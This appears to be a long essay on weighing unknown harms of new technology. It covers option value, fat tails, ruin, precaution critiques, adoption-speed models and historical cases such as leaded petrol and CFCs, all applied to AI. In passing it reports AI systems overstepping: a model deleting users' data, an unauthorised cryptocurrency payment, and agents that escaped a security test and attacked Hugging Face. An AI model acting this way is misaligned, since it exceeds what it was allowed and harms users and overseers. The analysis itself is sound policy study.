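Irreversibility gives a more practical reason to take unknown harms seriously. The classic treatment, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), considers a wilderness that a government could develop now or later but could never restore.

Suppose a government can permanently develop a valley now or wait. Developing it is worth 2 more than preserving it in the first period, and either 10 more or 10 less in the second, with equal chances. Developing now is therefore worth 2 on average. If the government will learn nothing before the second period, waiting is worth 0 and it should go ahead. But if it will know the answer by then, waiting is worth 5, because half the time it develops the valley and gains 10, and half the time it leaves the valley alone. Economists call the 5 added by being able to learn before committing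 quasi-option value.

Waiting is still better even though the possible gain and loss in the second period cancel exactly, as the argument for zero weight assumes unknown effects do. The result doesn't depend on a special fear of loss, since this government cares only about averages. It requires only that people can learn something useful and that one of the choices is permanent.

Both conditions can fail. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* notes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance. Delay can also be irreversible. In climate policy, carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but money spent on the wrong power plants can't be recovered either. If a patient dies while a developer holds back a useful medical system, that loss is also permanent. Risk assessors therefore have to count the irreversible losses from both acting and delaying.

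### When rare losses dominate the sum

Arrow and Fisher's argument works with moderate losses, but the economist Martin Weitzman was concerned with losses that are very unlikely and almost unlimited. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1 billion, a 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $100 billion, and so on. Each adds $100 million to the expected loss, so stopping the list at any point understates the total.

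A distribution has a fat tail if the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that ignorance makes tails fat. Extreme events are rare, so experience provides little evidence of how likely they are. Someone who is unsure how widely outcomes vary has to allow for very wide variation, and so has to assign disasters a higher probability. Weitzman used 22 studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, along with a rough allowance for gases released by the warming itself. He estimated a 5% chance that eventual warming would exceed 10°C and a 1% chance that it would exceed 20°C, both approximate figures that he called "unbelievably crude".

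Under Weitzman's assumptions, the expected benefit of saving a little more for the future is infinite, a result known as the dismal theorem. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then gives no usable answer unless the analyst limits how bad a catastrophe can be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit. The argument seems to apply at least as strongly to advanced AI, since people have far less experience with AI than with the climate.

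Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that fat tails alone do not produce the theorem's result. If each loss on the list above were 100 times less likely than the one before, the tail would still be fat, but the expected loss would be finite, at about $111 million. The theorem also requires people to regard losing everything as infinitely bad. Nordhaus argues that such people would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros, which no real society would do. If losing everything is extremely bad but not infinitely bad, the sum is finite.

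This objection succeeds against the infinite version. It is weaker against the claim that rare disasters deserve heavy weight, partly because nobody can be confident in a probability as small as the asteroid's when the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to his specific mathematics. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, agreed that tail events need careful analysis and found no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

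Nordhaus also offers a test that doesn't require settling the mathematics. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a geological fault, based only on earthquakes likely to happen once a century. It can repeat the analysis for earthquakes that happen once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand, and so on. The rarest earthquakes matter to the decision if the safe distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, but not if it stays near 100. An AI developer could do the same by imagining worse and worse surprises from a model. If close monitoring and an off switch remain the best response in every case, the developer doesn't need to know how bad the worst surprise could be.

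Nordhaus also points out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If no available precaution could prevent a catastrophe, that catastrophe is not a reason to take any of them, however bad it would be. So a developer should ask how much each precaution would reduce the chance of the worst outcomes, which may be easier to judge than the chance itself.

### Ruin

A gambler who stakes everything each round on a 60% chance of doubling the money and a 40% chance of losing it makes an average profit of 20% a round. After ten rounds, the average fortune is 6.2 times the original stake. But a single loss ends the game, so the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing, and the average comes entirely from the 0.6% of gamblers who win every round.

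Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014) that expected value is a poor guide to risks of ruin, meaning losses from which there is no recovery. It is a reasonable guide for someone who can lose and play again, but a small risk of ruin, taken repeatedly, eventually makes ruin almost certain. Their version of the precautionary principle therefore rules out such risks whatever the expected benefit, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes them.

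Taleb and colleagues reserved this rule for harms that can spread through a whole system. They applied it to genetically modified crops, which can reproduce and cross borders, but not to a single nuclear power plant, because the damage from an accident there stays largely local. The rule would not apply to most AI products, such as a scheduling assistant whose faults can hurt its users but not humanity. It could apply to a system that copies itself across the internet, since the damage might have no natural limit.

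The problem with the rule is that one can imagine almost any general technology leading to ruin, and the rule applies however implausible that outcome is. The decision then depends on someone's judgment about which outcomes to take seriously, which is difficult when nobody can describe the harm. Refusing a technology could also lead to ruin, for instance if it would have stopped a pandemic.

### The risks of not acting

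The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this last point into a general objection to precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A medicines regulator that demands more testing keeps dangerous drugs off the market but also holds back drugs that would have saved lives. A country that closes its nuclear plants may burn more coal. A rule against any step that might do serious harm therefore forbids every option, including doing nothing.

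Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle useful only because they overlook some of the risks. They notice vivid dangers more than familiar ones, and care more about losses than about benefits they never received. If an AI deletes a database, the owner knows and is angry, but nobody knows which patients a withheld model would have helped. The bias can also favor release, since a company that sees its revenue every morning may find the benefits more vivid than any danger.

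Sunstein defends a narrower rule for cases where some outcomes would be catastrophic and nobody can assign probabilities to them. In those cases, it can make sense to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Officials should still weigh the precaution's downsides and check that it doesn't carry catastrophic risks of its own. This rule is much more usable than a ban on everything uncertain, but it only works if people can identify each option's worst outcome and rank those outcomes. If one person argues that holding back AI would leave the world open to a pandemic, and another that releasing it would cause one, officials can't use the rule to choose between the two options.

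Sunstein's objection refutes precaution as a universal rule. It is much weaker against Arrow and Fisher's argument, which already counts what is lost by waiting. In the valley example, the government gave up 2 in the first period to gain 5 later.

### How fast to adopt a technology that might be dangerous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, combine learning and irreversibility in a model of how quickly an economy should adopt a technology like AI. Every sector starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster but may eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, each sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

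Nobody knows at the start whether there will be a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that there ever will be. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a 20% initial chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it has a 5% chance of arriving each year. A sector that has adopted the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to give it up, and the damage ranges across sectors from one to five times the sector's output. With these numbers, a sector should adopt the new technology once

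Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the sector's gain this year from using the new technology, of quality Q_N, instead of the old one, of quality Q_O. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is its yearly chance of arriving if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Together they give the probability that the sector gets stuck this year, which is 0.5% at the start. The bracket is what the sector would then lose for good, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ is 4%, and g_O and g_N are the growth rates of the two technologies.

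Adoption should be gradual because each year without a disaster makes the left side of the condition larger and μ smaller. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first, and the most dangerous ones should wait until a disaster looks very unlikely. The table shows what the condition implies if the old technology improves by 2% a year and no disaster occurs.

| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Share of sectors adopting if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Share adopting if it improves 3.8% a year |
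|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts to be adopted slightly earlier because it overtakes the old one sooner, but from about year 22 it should spread more slowly, for two reasons. First, damage grows with capability, so being stuck with a faster-growing technology is worse. A permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. Second, delay gives up a smaller share of the benefit, because almost all of the benefit lies in the distant future.

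The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, so faster growth calls for faster but still gradual adoption. However, if the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer. This applies directly to harms that nobody has described.

The dates deserve little trust. Acemoglu and Lensman chose the 20% initial probability of disaster by doubling the roughly 10% risk of existential catastrophe reported in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. If the initial probability were 5%, full adoption at the slower growth rate would come after about 24 years instead of 43. The long wait at the start is also partly due to the assumption that the new technology begins no better than the old one. These doubts do not affect the order of adoption, which runs from the least dangerous uses to the most dangerous.

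In this model, unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order across sectors. Disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve the outcome by allowing the technology immediately in low-risk sectors and temporarily banning it in the others.

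### When only use reveals the harm

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, calls this lab learning and compares it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. If nobody adopts it, society learns nothing by waiting, so the case for delay disappears.

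Suppose AI yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it does 30 of damage in each period of use. People can give it up at any time, and full use in the first period reveals whether it is harmful. The expected value of a single period is 10 − 12 = −2, so a society that expected to learn nothing would refuse AI. But there is a 60% chance that AI proves safe and yields another 10 in the second period, which adds 6 and brings the total expected value to 4. In this example, a society that expects a loss in the first period should still adopt AI, because it can then continue only if AI proves safe.

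Gans finds that when adoption cannot be undone, learning by doing makes optimists more cautious and can make pessimists bolder. An optimist who would otherwise have adopted everywhere holds some sectors back in case bad news arrives. A pessimist who would otherwise have refused may start on a small scale, as long as good news could justify going further. In the model, if the benefits and the expected harm exactly balance and later gains count as much as earlier ones, the best first step is to adopt at half scale.

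The kind of learning that applies depends on the harm. Gans points out that societies already test medicines and building materials before use, which works because these products behave in much the same way afterwards. Testing works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial and still change how a whole population behaves. A laboratory test also wouldn't show both that generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder and that it might later give them better ways to learn.

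AI developers seem to learn about harms both from tests and from real use. OpenAI had some warning of the GPT-5.6 deletions from tests, but it learned what the warning meant in practice only from real users. Neither source guarantees that a developer will notice a harm promptly, and OpenAI noticed the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment months late. Both economic models leave out this problem, because in them the decision-maker receives a signal of harm as soon as it exists.

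Gans's argument is also weakest for catastrophes, because learning by doing cannot prevent a catastrophe that is itself the first clear sign of danger. He is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which have precedents and allow governments to respond.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) gives more moderate practical advice than the theory might suggest. He argues for small-scale experiments that identify harms while people can still limit the damage. He also favours funding several AI designs, so that regulators have alternatives if the dominant one proves harmful. Those alternatives are useful even though a variety of designs may add new ways to fail.

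### A worked example

A technology yields 10 in each of two periods if everyone adopts it. It has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault, which would cause 150 in damage at full scale. Full adoption is permanent, but a trial at one-tenth scale can be shut down. The trial has one-tenth of the return and damage, and it reveals the fault if there is one.

| Choice in the first period | Research can reveal the fault | Only use reveals the fault | Only use reveals it, and people can undo the harm at a total cost of 30 |
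|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt fully | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| Run a one-tenth trial | 8.5 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
| Wait | 9 | 0 | 7 |

Full adoption is worth 5, a gain of 20 over the two periods minus an expected loss of 15. If research reveals the fault, waiting is worth 9, because it gives up the first period's gain but leaves a 90% chance of safely gaining 10 in the second. If only use reveals the fault, waiting reveals nothing about it. Adopting in the second period would then gain 10 but lose 15 on average, so the best choice is to refuse, and waiting is worth 0. The trial is worth 8.5, because it gains 1 in the first period, loses 1.5 on average through the fault, and leaves the same 90% chance of gaining 10.

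In the last column, society adopts the technology and withdraws it if the fault appears. It gains 10 in the first period and an average of 9 in the second, but loses an average of 3 through the fault, for a total of 16. In this case, caution gives up more than it saves. So the right choice depends on where people can learn about the fault and whether they can undo the harm.

If the fault is permanent, the trial is better than full adoption whenever the fault would cost more than about 111. So a developer who doesn't know whether an unknown harm would cost 150 or 1,500 should still run the trial, provided it is reliable.

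A trial's weak point is that it can miss the fault. Under Gans's assumption, a trial at one-tenth scale would detect the fault only one time in ten. If nothing went wrong in the trial, the probability of a fault would fall only from 10% to 9.1%, and expanding to full scale would lose money on average. The trial has to detect the fault at least 72% of the time to be worth more than immediate full adoption. Waiting for research is worthwhile only if the research detects the fault at least 71% of the time.

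Small trials probably meet that standard for faults that appear with individual users, such as a tendency to delete files. They are much less likely to catch structural effects, which may appear only when most of a population uses the same system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes that a regulator first decide whether a system can be released immediately or needs a controlled test, and then use the test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. The controlled test has the same weakness as small trials if the harm appears only at scale.

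A trial also has to contain the damage. Suppose the fault would cause a loss of 250 and could spread beyond the trial, so that even one-tenth adoption risked the full loss. The trial would then be worth −15 and full adoption −5. Unless research could find the fault first, the best choice would be not to adopt the technology.

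## What earlier technologies did that their makers did not intend

The best-known collection of cases in which earlier technologies had hidden faults is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), followed by a second volume in 2013. The agency looked mainly for technologies that had gone wrong, so a developer can't use the collection to count how often such faults occurred, which might be a first step in estimating the chance of one in a new AI system. The collection is much better evidence of what happens between the first warning of a harm and the first action against it.

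### Two volumes of missed warnings

The first volume has 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. The agency picked hazards whose effects people understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. It asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators and others did about it, what losses their action or inaction caused, and what later decision-makers could learn. The second volume adds nine chapters on missed warnings, including mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan. It also covers newer technologies whose harms were still in dispute, such as mobile phones and nanotechnology.

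In most of these cases, someone gave a warning long before anyone acted on it. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured people who breathed it. Britain decided to ban white asbestos a hundred years later, when asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year there. The European Environment Agency reviewed nine chapters in the second volume of its report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* and concluded that there had been more than enough evidence to act much earlier, and that the companies responsible were slow to respond and sometimes obstructive.

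Many of the contributors had taken part in these disputes. Joe Farman, who wrote the chapter on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it. The agency disclosed their involvement. People who know a case that well are useful, but they are unlikely to conclude that the warnings were weak.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop petrol from igniting too early in its new engines. Its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, found that tetraethyl lead prevented this. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the first warning about the new fuel to 1922, when the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger at street level on busy roads. The head of the service asked General Motors whether it had considered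 the danger. Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, although it had no experimental data, and that the average street would probably have no detectable lead.

Workers who made the lead additive for petrol soon began to hallucinate. Five died at one plant in New Jersey in October 1924, and at least six more died at two other sites. At a one-day Public Health Service conference the following May, Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God". The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public noticed.

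A committee then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure or wider use might change that conclusion. It urged the government to keep studying the additive. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the companies that sold the additive paid for all the research on it.

That research had a basic flaw. The industry's toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who did not handle the additive and later in farmers outside Mexico City. He concluded that these amounts were natural and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Kehoe's comparison groups were contaminated too. Patterson and his colleagues found that modern people carried about 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors.

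The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, 51 years after Clark's warning. Between 1976 and 1980, the lead used in petrol fell by half and the lead in the average American's blood fell by 37%. According to Dawn's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings*, the United Nations estimates that ending leaded petrol worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year and is worth $2.44 trillion. The dollar figure comes from a 2010 study and partly reflects a fall in crime, though researchers still dispute the link between lead and crime.

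Experts foresaw this harm in outline, but the companies and the government carried on. Haven Emerson, a professor of public health, told the 1925 conference that counting deaths would miss mental disabilities. Nobody that year predicted a loss of about five IQ points in children who looked healthy, which Needleman found in 1979 by measuring the lead in their milk teeth. Everyone at the conference knew that lead was poisonous, but they disagreed about whether the amounts in the street were large enough to matter, and the burden of proof fell on the people who thought they were.

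The companies also argued that they had no alternative to lead. In 1921, Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised the fuel there, though he admitted that alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. Once General Motors had invested in lead, he and his superior denied that any substitute existed.

### CFCs

Midgley went on to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which became standard in refrigerators and spray cans. They seemed safer than earlier refrigerants, which were toxic or flammable, because they reacted with almost nothing. Benedick, who negotiated the later treaty for the United States, writes that for decades nobody suspected that they did any harm.

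CFCs were dangerous because of the same stability that made them safe to handle. Nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many molecules of ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Some CFCs last more than a century in the air, according to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, so the damage continues long after people stop making them.

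The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published this prediction in 1974, before anyone had observed ozone loss from CFCs. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans within about four years, well ahead of most of Europe. In 1985 Farman and his colleagues reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first aimed only to halve emissions. They later agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996 and elsewhere by 2010.

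Most estimates of the harm from CFCs are of how much was avoided. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts. Such figures depend on guesses about how much CFC use would have grown without the treaty.

The European Environment Agency classes the danger to the ozone layer before 1974 as ignorance, meaning that nobody knew the possible effects, let alone their probabilities. A chemist in 1935 could hardly have predicted the loss of ozone, but could have asked where a gas goes if nothing destroys it. The agency recommends treating a substance's persistence as a warning sign.

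The world was also lucky. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, thought that an end to the problem was in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. He argued that if industry had happened to use bromine in its products instead, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere by the 1970s, before anyone was ready for it.

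Governments acted much faster on CFCs than on lead in petrol, even though the early evidence against CFCs was weaker. Lead had already killed workers by 1925, whereas the case against CFCs in 1974 was still theoretical. Part of the reason is probably that people could easily give up spray cans, while the petrol companies had persuaded officials that lead was essential. Independent scientists were also studying the ozone layer, but the companies controlled the research on lead for decades.

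### The search for false alarms

A collection of missed warnings cannot show how often warnings are wrong. The agency asked industry representatives for examples of false alarms for its first volume, but got none it considered suitable. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner then searched systematically for false alarms and reported the results in a chapter of the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

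Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation or needless scares. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. High confidence begins at 67% on the scale they borrowed from climate science. They checked each case against international scientific reviews, then national reviews where there were no international ones, and finally journal articles. The numbers below come from their list.

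| Category | What it means | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | Evidence shows that the danger exists | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Undecided | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | People worried, but no government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | The critics overlooked another danger from the same source | 7 | Nuclear power |
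| One risk traded for another | Acting against one danger could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | A government acted and the danger did not exist | 4 | Saccharin |

The critics had been careless. Their supposed false alarms included global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer.

Of the four real false alarms, the most costly was the American swine flu programme. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. New strains had always returned as epidemics the next season, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases, six of them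 fatal, and the disease was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among the unvaccinated. The epidemic never came, but the programme cost over $100 million and the lawsuits probably cost about as much.

One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the signs of an epidemic were clearer. That would have kept the option of vaccinating open, just as preserving a wilderness keeps open the option of developing it in Arrow and Fisher's argument. But officials feared that people would die before the vaccine reached them, so waiting could also have done permanent harm.

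The other three did less damage. The United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it gave rats bladder cancer, through a mechanism that later proved not to matter in humans. American regulators held back food irradiation, which kills bacteria, after some animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to plant extra maize because it expected Southern corn leaf blight to return. The blight returned but destroyed much less than it had the year before.

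Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings and that fear of them is misplaced. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that critics of regulation had proved very few of their examples of false alarms. The sample could not include false alarms that no critic had written about.

The share of false alarms also depends on the 32 undecided cases. Without them, there were 28 real risks and 4 false alarms, so one in eight was false. If half of the undecided cases proved harmless and governments had acted on all of them, there would be 44 real risks and 20 false alarms, so nearly one in three would be false. The agency may have raised a false alarm itself. It warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 of a possible link between mobile phones and head cancers, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found that mobile phones probably do not cause brain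 cancer.

The definition leaves out overreaction to dangers that are real but small. Fear of nuclear power can never count as a false alarm under it, because reactors sometimes have serious accidents. Yet replacing nuclear power with coal may cause more deaths through air pollution than it prevents. Hansen and Tickner reply that high costs contributed more than fear to the decline in American reactor building. That is a reasonable point about the United States, but the definition still excludes overreaction to small dangers.

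Counting false alarms is also a poor way to judge caution. Suppose a precaution costs $5 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, and the danger has a 10% chance of being real. Taking the precaution is right because it prevents an average loss of $10 million, twice what it costs, but nine out of ten such precautions will turn out to be unnecessary. A very low rate of false alarms could therefore mean regulators were waiting too long. Hansen and Tickner similarly suggest that regulators try so hard to avoid false alarms that they miss real dangers.

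Finally, the sample covers only health and the environment, so it omits fears such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. It also leaves out every harmless technology that never worried anyone. If 1,000 new products reached the market and 20 did serious harm, a collection like the agency's could contain all 20 and none of the other 980. The sample therefore provides no base rate of harm to apply to a new AI system.

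### Good surprises

The agency collected harms, but some of the same histories include benefits that nobody planned. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters to meet new limits on air pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so leaded petrol had to be phased out, and a measure against other pollutants helped to protect children's brains. CFCs were phased out to protect the ozone layer, but they are also powerful greenhouse gases. Phasing them out had a climate benefit equivalent to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, according to slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment. Even the swine flu programme left behind a national system for tracking disease.

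Technologies can also have unintended benefits. The American military built GPS to guide its forces, and farmers now use it to steer tractors. Chemists sold aspirin for pain decades before doctors found that it could help prevent heart attacks. Any estimate of the net effect of unintended consequences has to include benefits like these. But they don't make the harms smaller, and the people who benefit are often not those who were harmed.

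### What is different about AI

The table compares AI with three earlier technologies on features that affect how easily people can notice a harm and correct it.

| | Electricity | Nuclear power | Social media | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | About four decades from the first power stations to half of American homes | Four decades to reach about 17% of the world's electricity, its peak | Eight years for Facebook to reach a billion users | Under three years for ChatGPT to reach 800 million weekly users |
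| Range of uses | Very wide | Narrow, mostly electricity | Communication and advertising | Very wide |
| Can it carry out tasks by itself? | No | No | Partly, since algorithms choose what people see | Yes, when it runs as an agent |
| Developers | Many | Few, under government licence | A few large companies | A few leaders, and many who build on open-weight models |
| Can people withdraw it? | Hardly, once they depend on it | Plants can close, but the waste remains | A company can change its service in a day, though habits remain | Yes if the developer hosts the model, no once others have copied it |

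Speed matters because of Henderson's prediction. Leaded petrol took about a decade to become nearly universal in the United States, and by then nobody had measured its effects on the public. A popular AI product can spread faster. Wide use also creates Kehoe's problem. If nearly every student uses a chatbot, researchers studying its effect on learning will struggle to find students it has not affected.

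Some AI harms are much easier to detect than lead poisoning. The developers who lost data to GPT-5.6 Sol found out without a scientific study, whereas researchers had to study milk teeth to detect the effects of lead. Harms to individual users are therefore easier to detect with AI than with leaded petrol, but slow changes in a whole population are harder to detect.

CFCs were dangerous because they persisted after their makers stopped producing them, and open-weight models persist in the same way. The agency's advice to treat persistence as a warning sign applies to these models even if nobody knows what faults they might have.

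None of the agency's cases involved a technology that could act on its own. An AI agent that meets an obstacle may try another route to its goal, which a chemical such as lead cannot do, so past experience with chemicals is a weak guide to that behaviour.

The Centre for Future Generations estimates that AI's effective capability grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year and contrasts this with solar power installations, which grew by a factor of 1.5 a year between 2001 and 2010. The two figures measure different things. The first multiplies growth in computing power by improvements in algorithms, while the second counts equipment in use. A model can become much more capable in a year without its users changing much about how they work.

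### Whether AI is a normal technology

That distinction is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform society. In their account, researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, and people and organisations then adopt the products and adjust to them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so rapid invention does not guarantee rapid economic change.

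This view has good historical support. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how factories gained little from electric motors until their owners rebuilt them around the motors, which took about four decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control of AI, and more and more human work to consist of controlling it. They think governments should concentrate on reducing uncertainty and making society resilient. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proves to be a normal technology.

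Some evidence from 2026 fits their account. OpenAI has the skills and the motive to use its own agents fully, yet the agents failed at most of the complex coding tasks involved in running its models. Gains reach some kinds of work long before others. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence against it, but only for the invention of methods, and doesn't show that hospitals or schools are adapting any faster.

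Their account applies less well to harms that do not depend on adoption. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a security test. The weaknesses that AI helped to find in cryptography could affect a bank that has never used AI. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from such events, and it can make them worse because fixes also spread slowly through thousands of organisations.

Even if AI is a normal technology, its unintended effects could be severe. Leaded petrol was a normal technology in every sense Narayanan and Kapoor use, and Americans had half a century to correct it. Time to correct a technology helps only if someone independent is measuring its effects and someone else has the power to act on the results.

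Narayanan and Kapoor also say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. A developer could agree that gradual change is the most likely future and still give heavy weight to a 5% chance of something much worse. The disagreement would then be about how much precautions would sacrifice if change is gradual. Independent monitoring would be worth having in both futures, while a long halt to research would sacrifice a great deal if AI is a normal technology.

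### Applying the agency's lessons

In *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, the risk scientist Andrew Maynard (2026), who co-wrote the nanotechnology chapter in the agency's second volume, asks how far the two volumes support the view of Nvidia's chief executive that AI safety is an engineering problem for the companies to solve. He also asks which of their lessons do not transfer to AI. The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 did much of the preparation, and Maynard reviewed the results. Claude's maker, Anthropic, is one of the companies whose conduct is at issue, so the agency's own text is worth consulting directly.

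Of the agency's twelve lessons, the one about keeping regulators independent of interested parties applies most clearly to AI. In the 1920s General Motors paid a government bureau to test leaded petrol on animals, and the bureau had to send its drafts to the Ethyl Corporation for approval. Anthropic's redactions in METR's 2026 assessment are somewhat similar, though METR told readers about them.

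Another lesson is to judge a technology under the conditions in which people will use it. The committee on leaded petrol examined a few hundred people while the fuel was new and knew this was too little evidence. Short tests of AI models have the same weakness. The agency also recommends keeping several technologies available for the same need, so that a surprise in one does less damage. It says asbestos and CFCs were hard to replace because they were near-monopolies. Many AI products now depend on a few companies' models and have a similar weakness.

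The agency's picture of companies that deny the danger fits AI companies less well. OpenAI published its test results on GPT-5.6's tendency to overstep, and was more open than the Ethyl Corporation ever was about leaded petrol. But it released the model anyway, so someone must still have the authority to act on a published warning. The leaded petrol committee also published a warning and asked for long-term research, which the government never funded.

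## Disasters that scientists assessed before going ahead

The committee that studied leaded petrol started work about two years after the fuel went on sale. In a few other cases, scientists asked beforehand whether their work could cause a catastrophe: the first atomic bomb, early genetic engineering and two particle colliders. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence that their reasoning was sound, because a project with a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe would also end without one 999 times out of 1,000.

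### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb might behave. Edward Teller asked what it would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release a lot of energy. If a bomb made the air hot enough for that, the energy might make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too and burn the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled in a 1991 interview that he had worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

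The fuller calculation is in report LA-602, which Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, thirteen months after the first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test. Bethe said that Konopinski had settled the question before the test. The three physicists compared how fast fusing nuclei add energy to the heated air with how fast its electrons lose energy as radiation, which escapes because air is transparent. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they assumed that every collision caused a reaction and that all the energy stayed where it was released.

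Even then, the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, used with perfect efficiency, while the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium.

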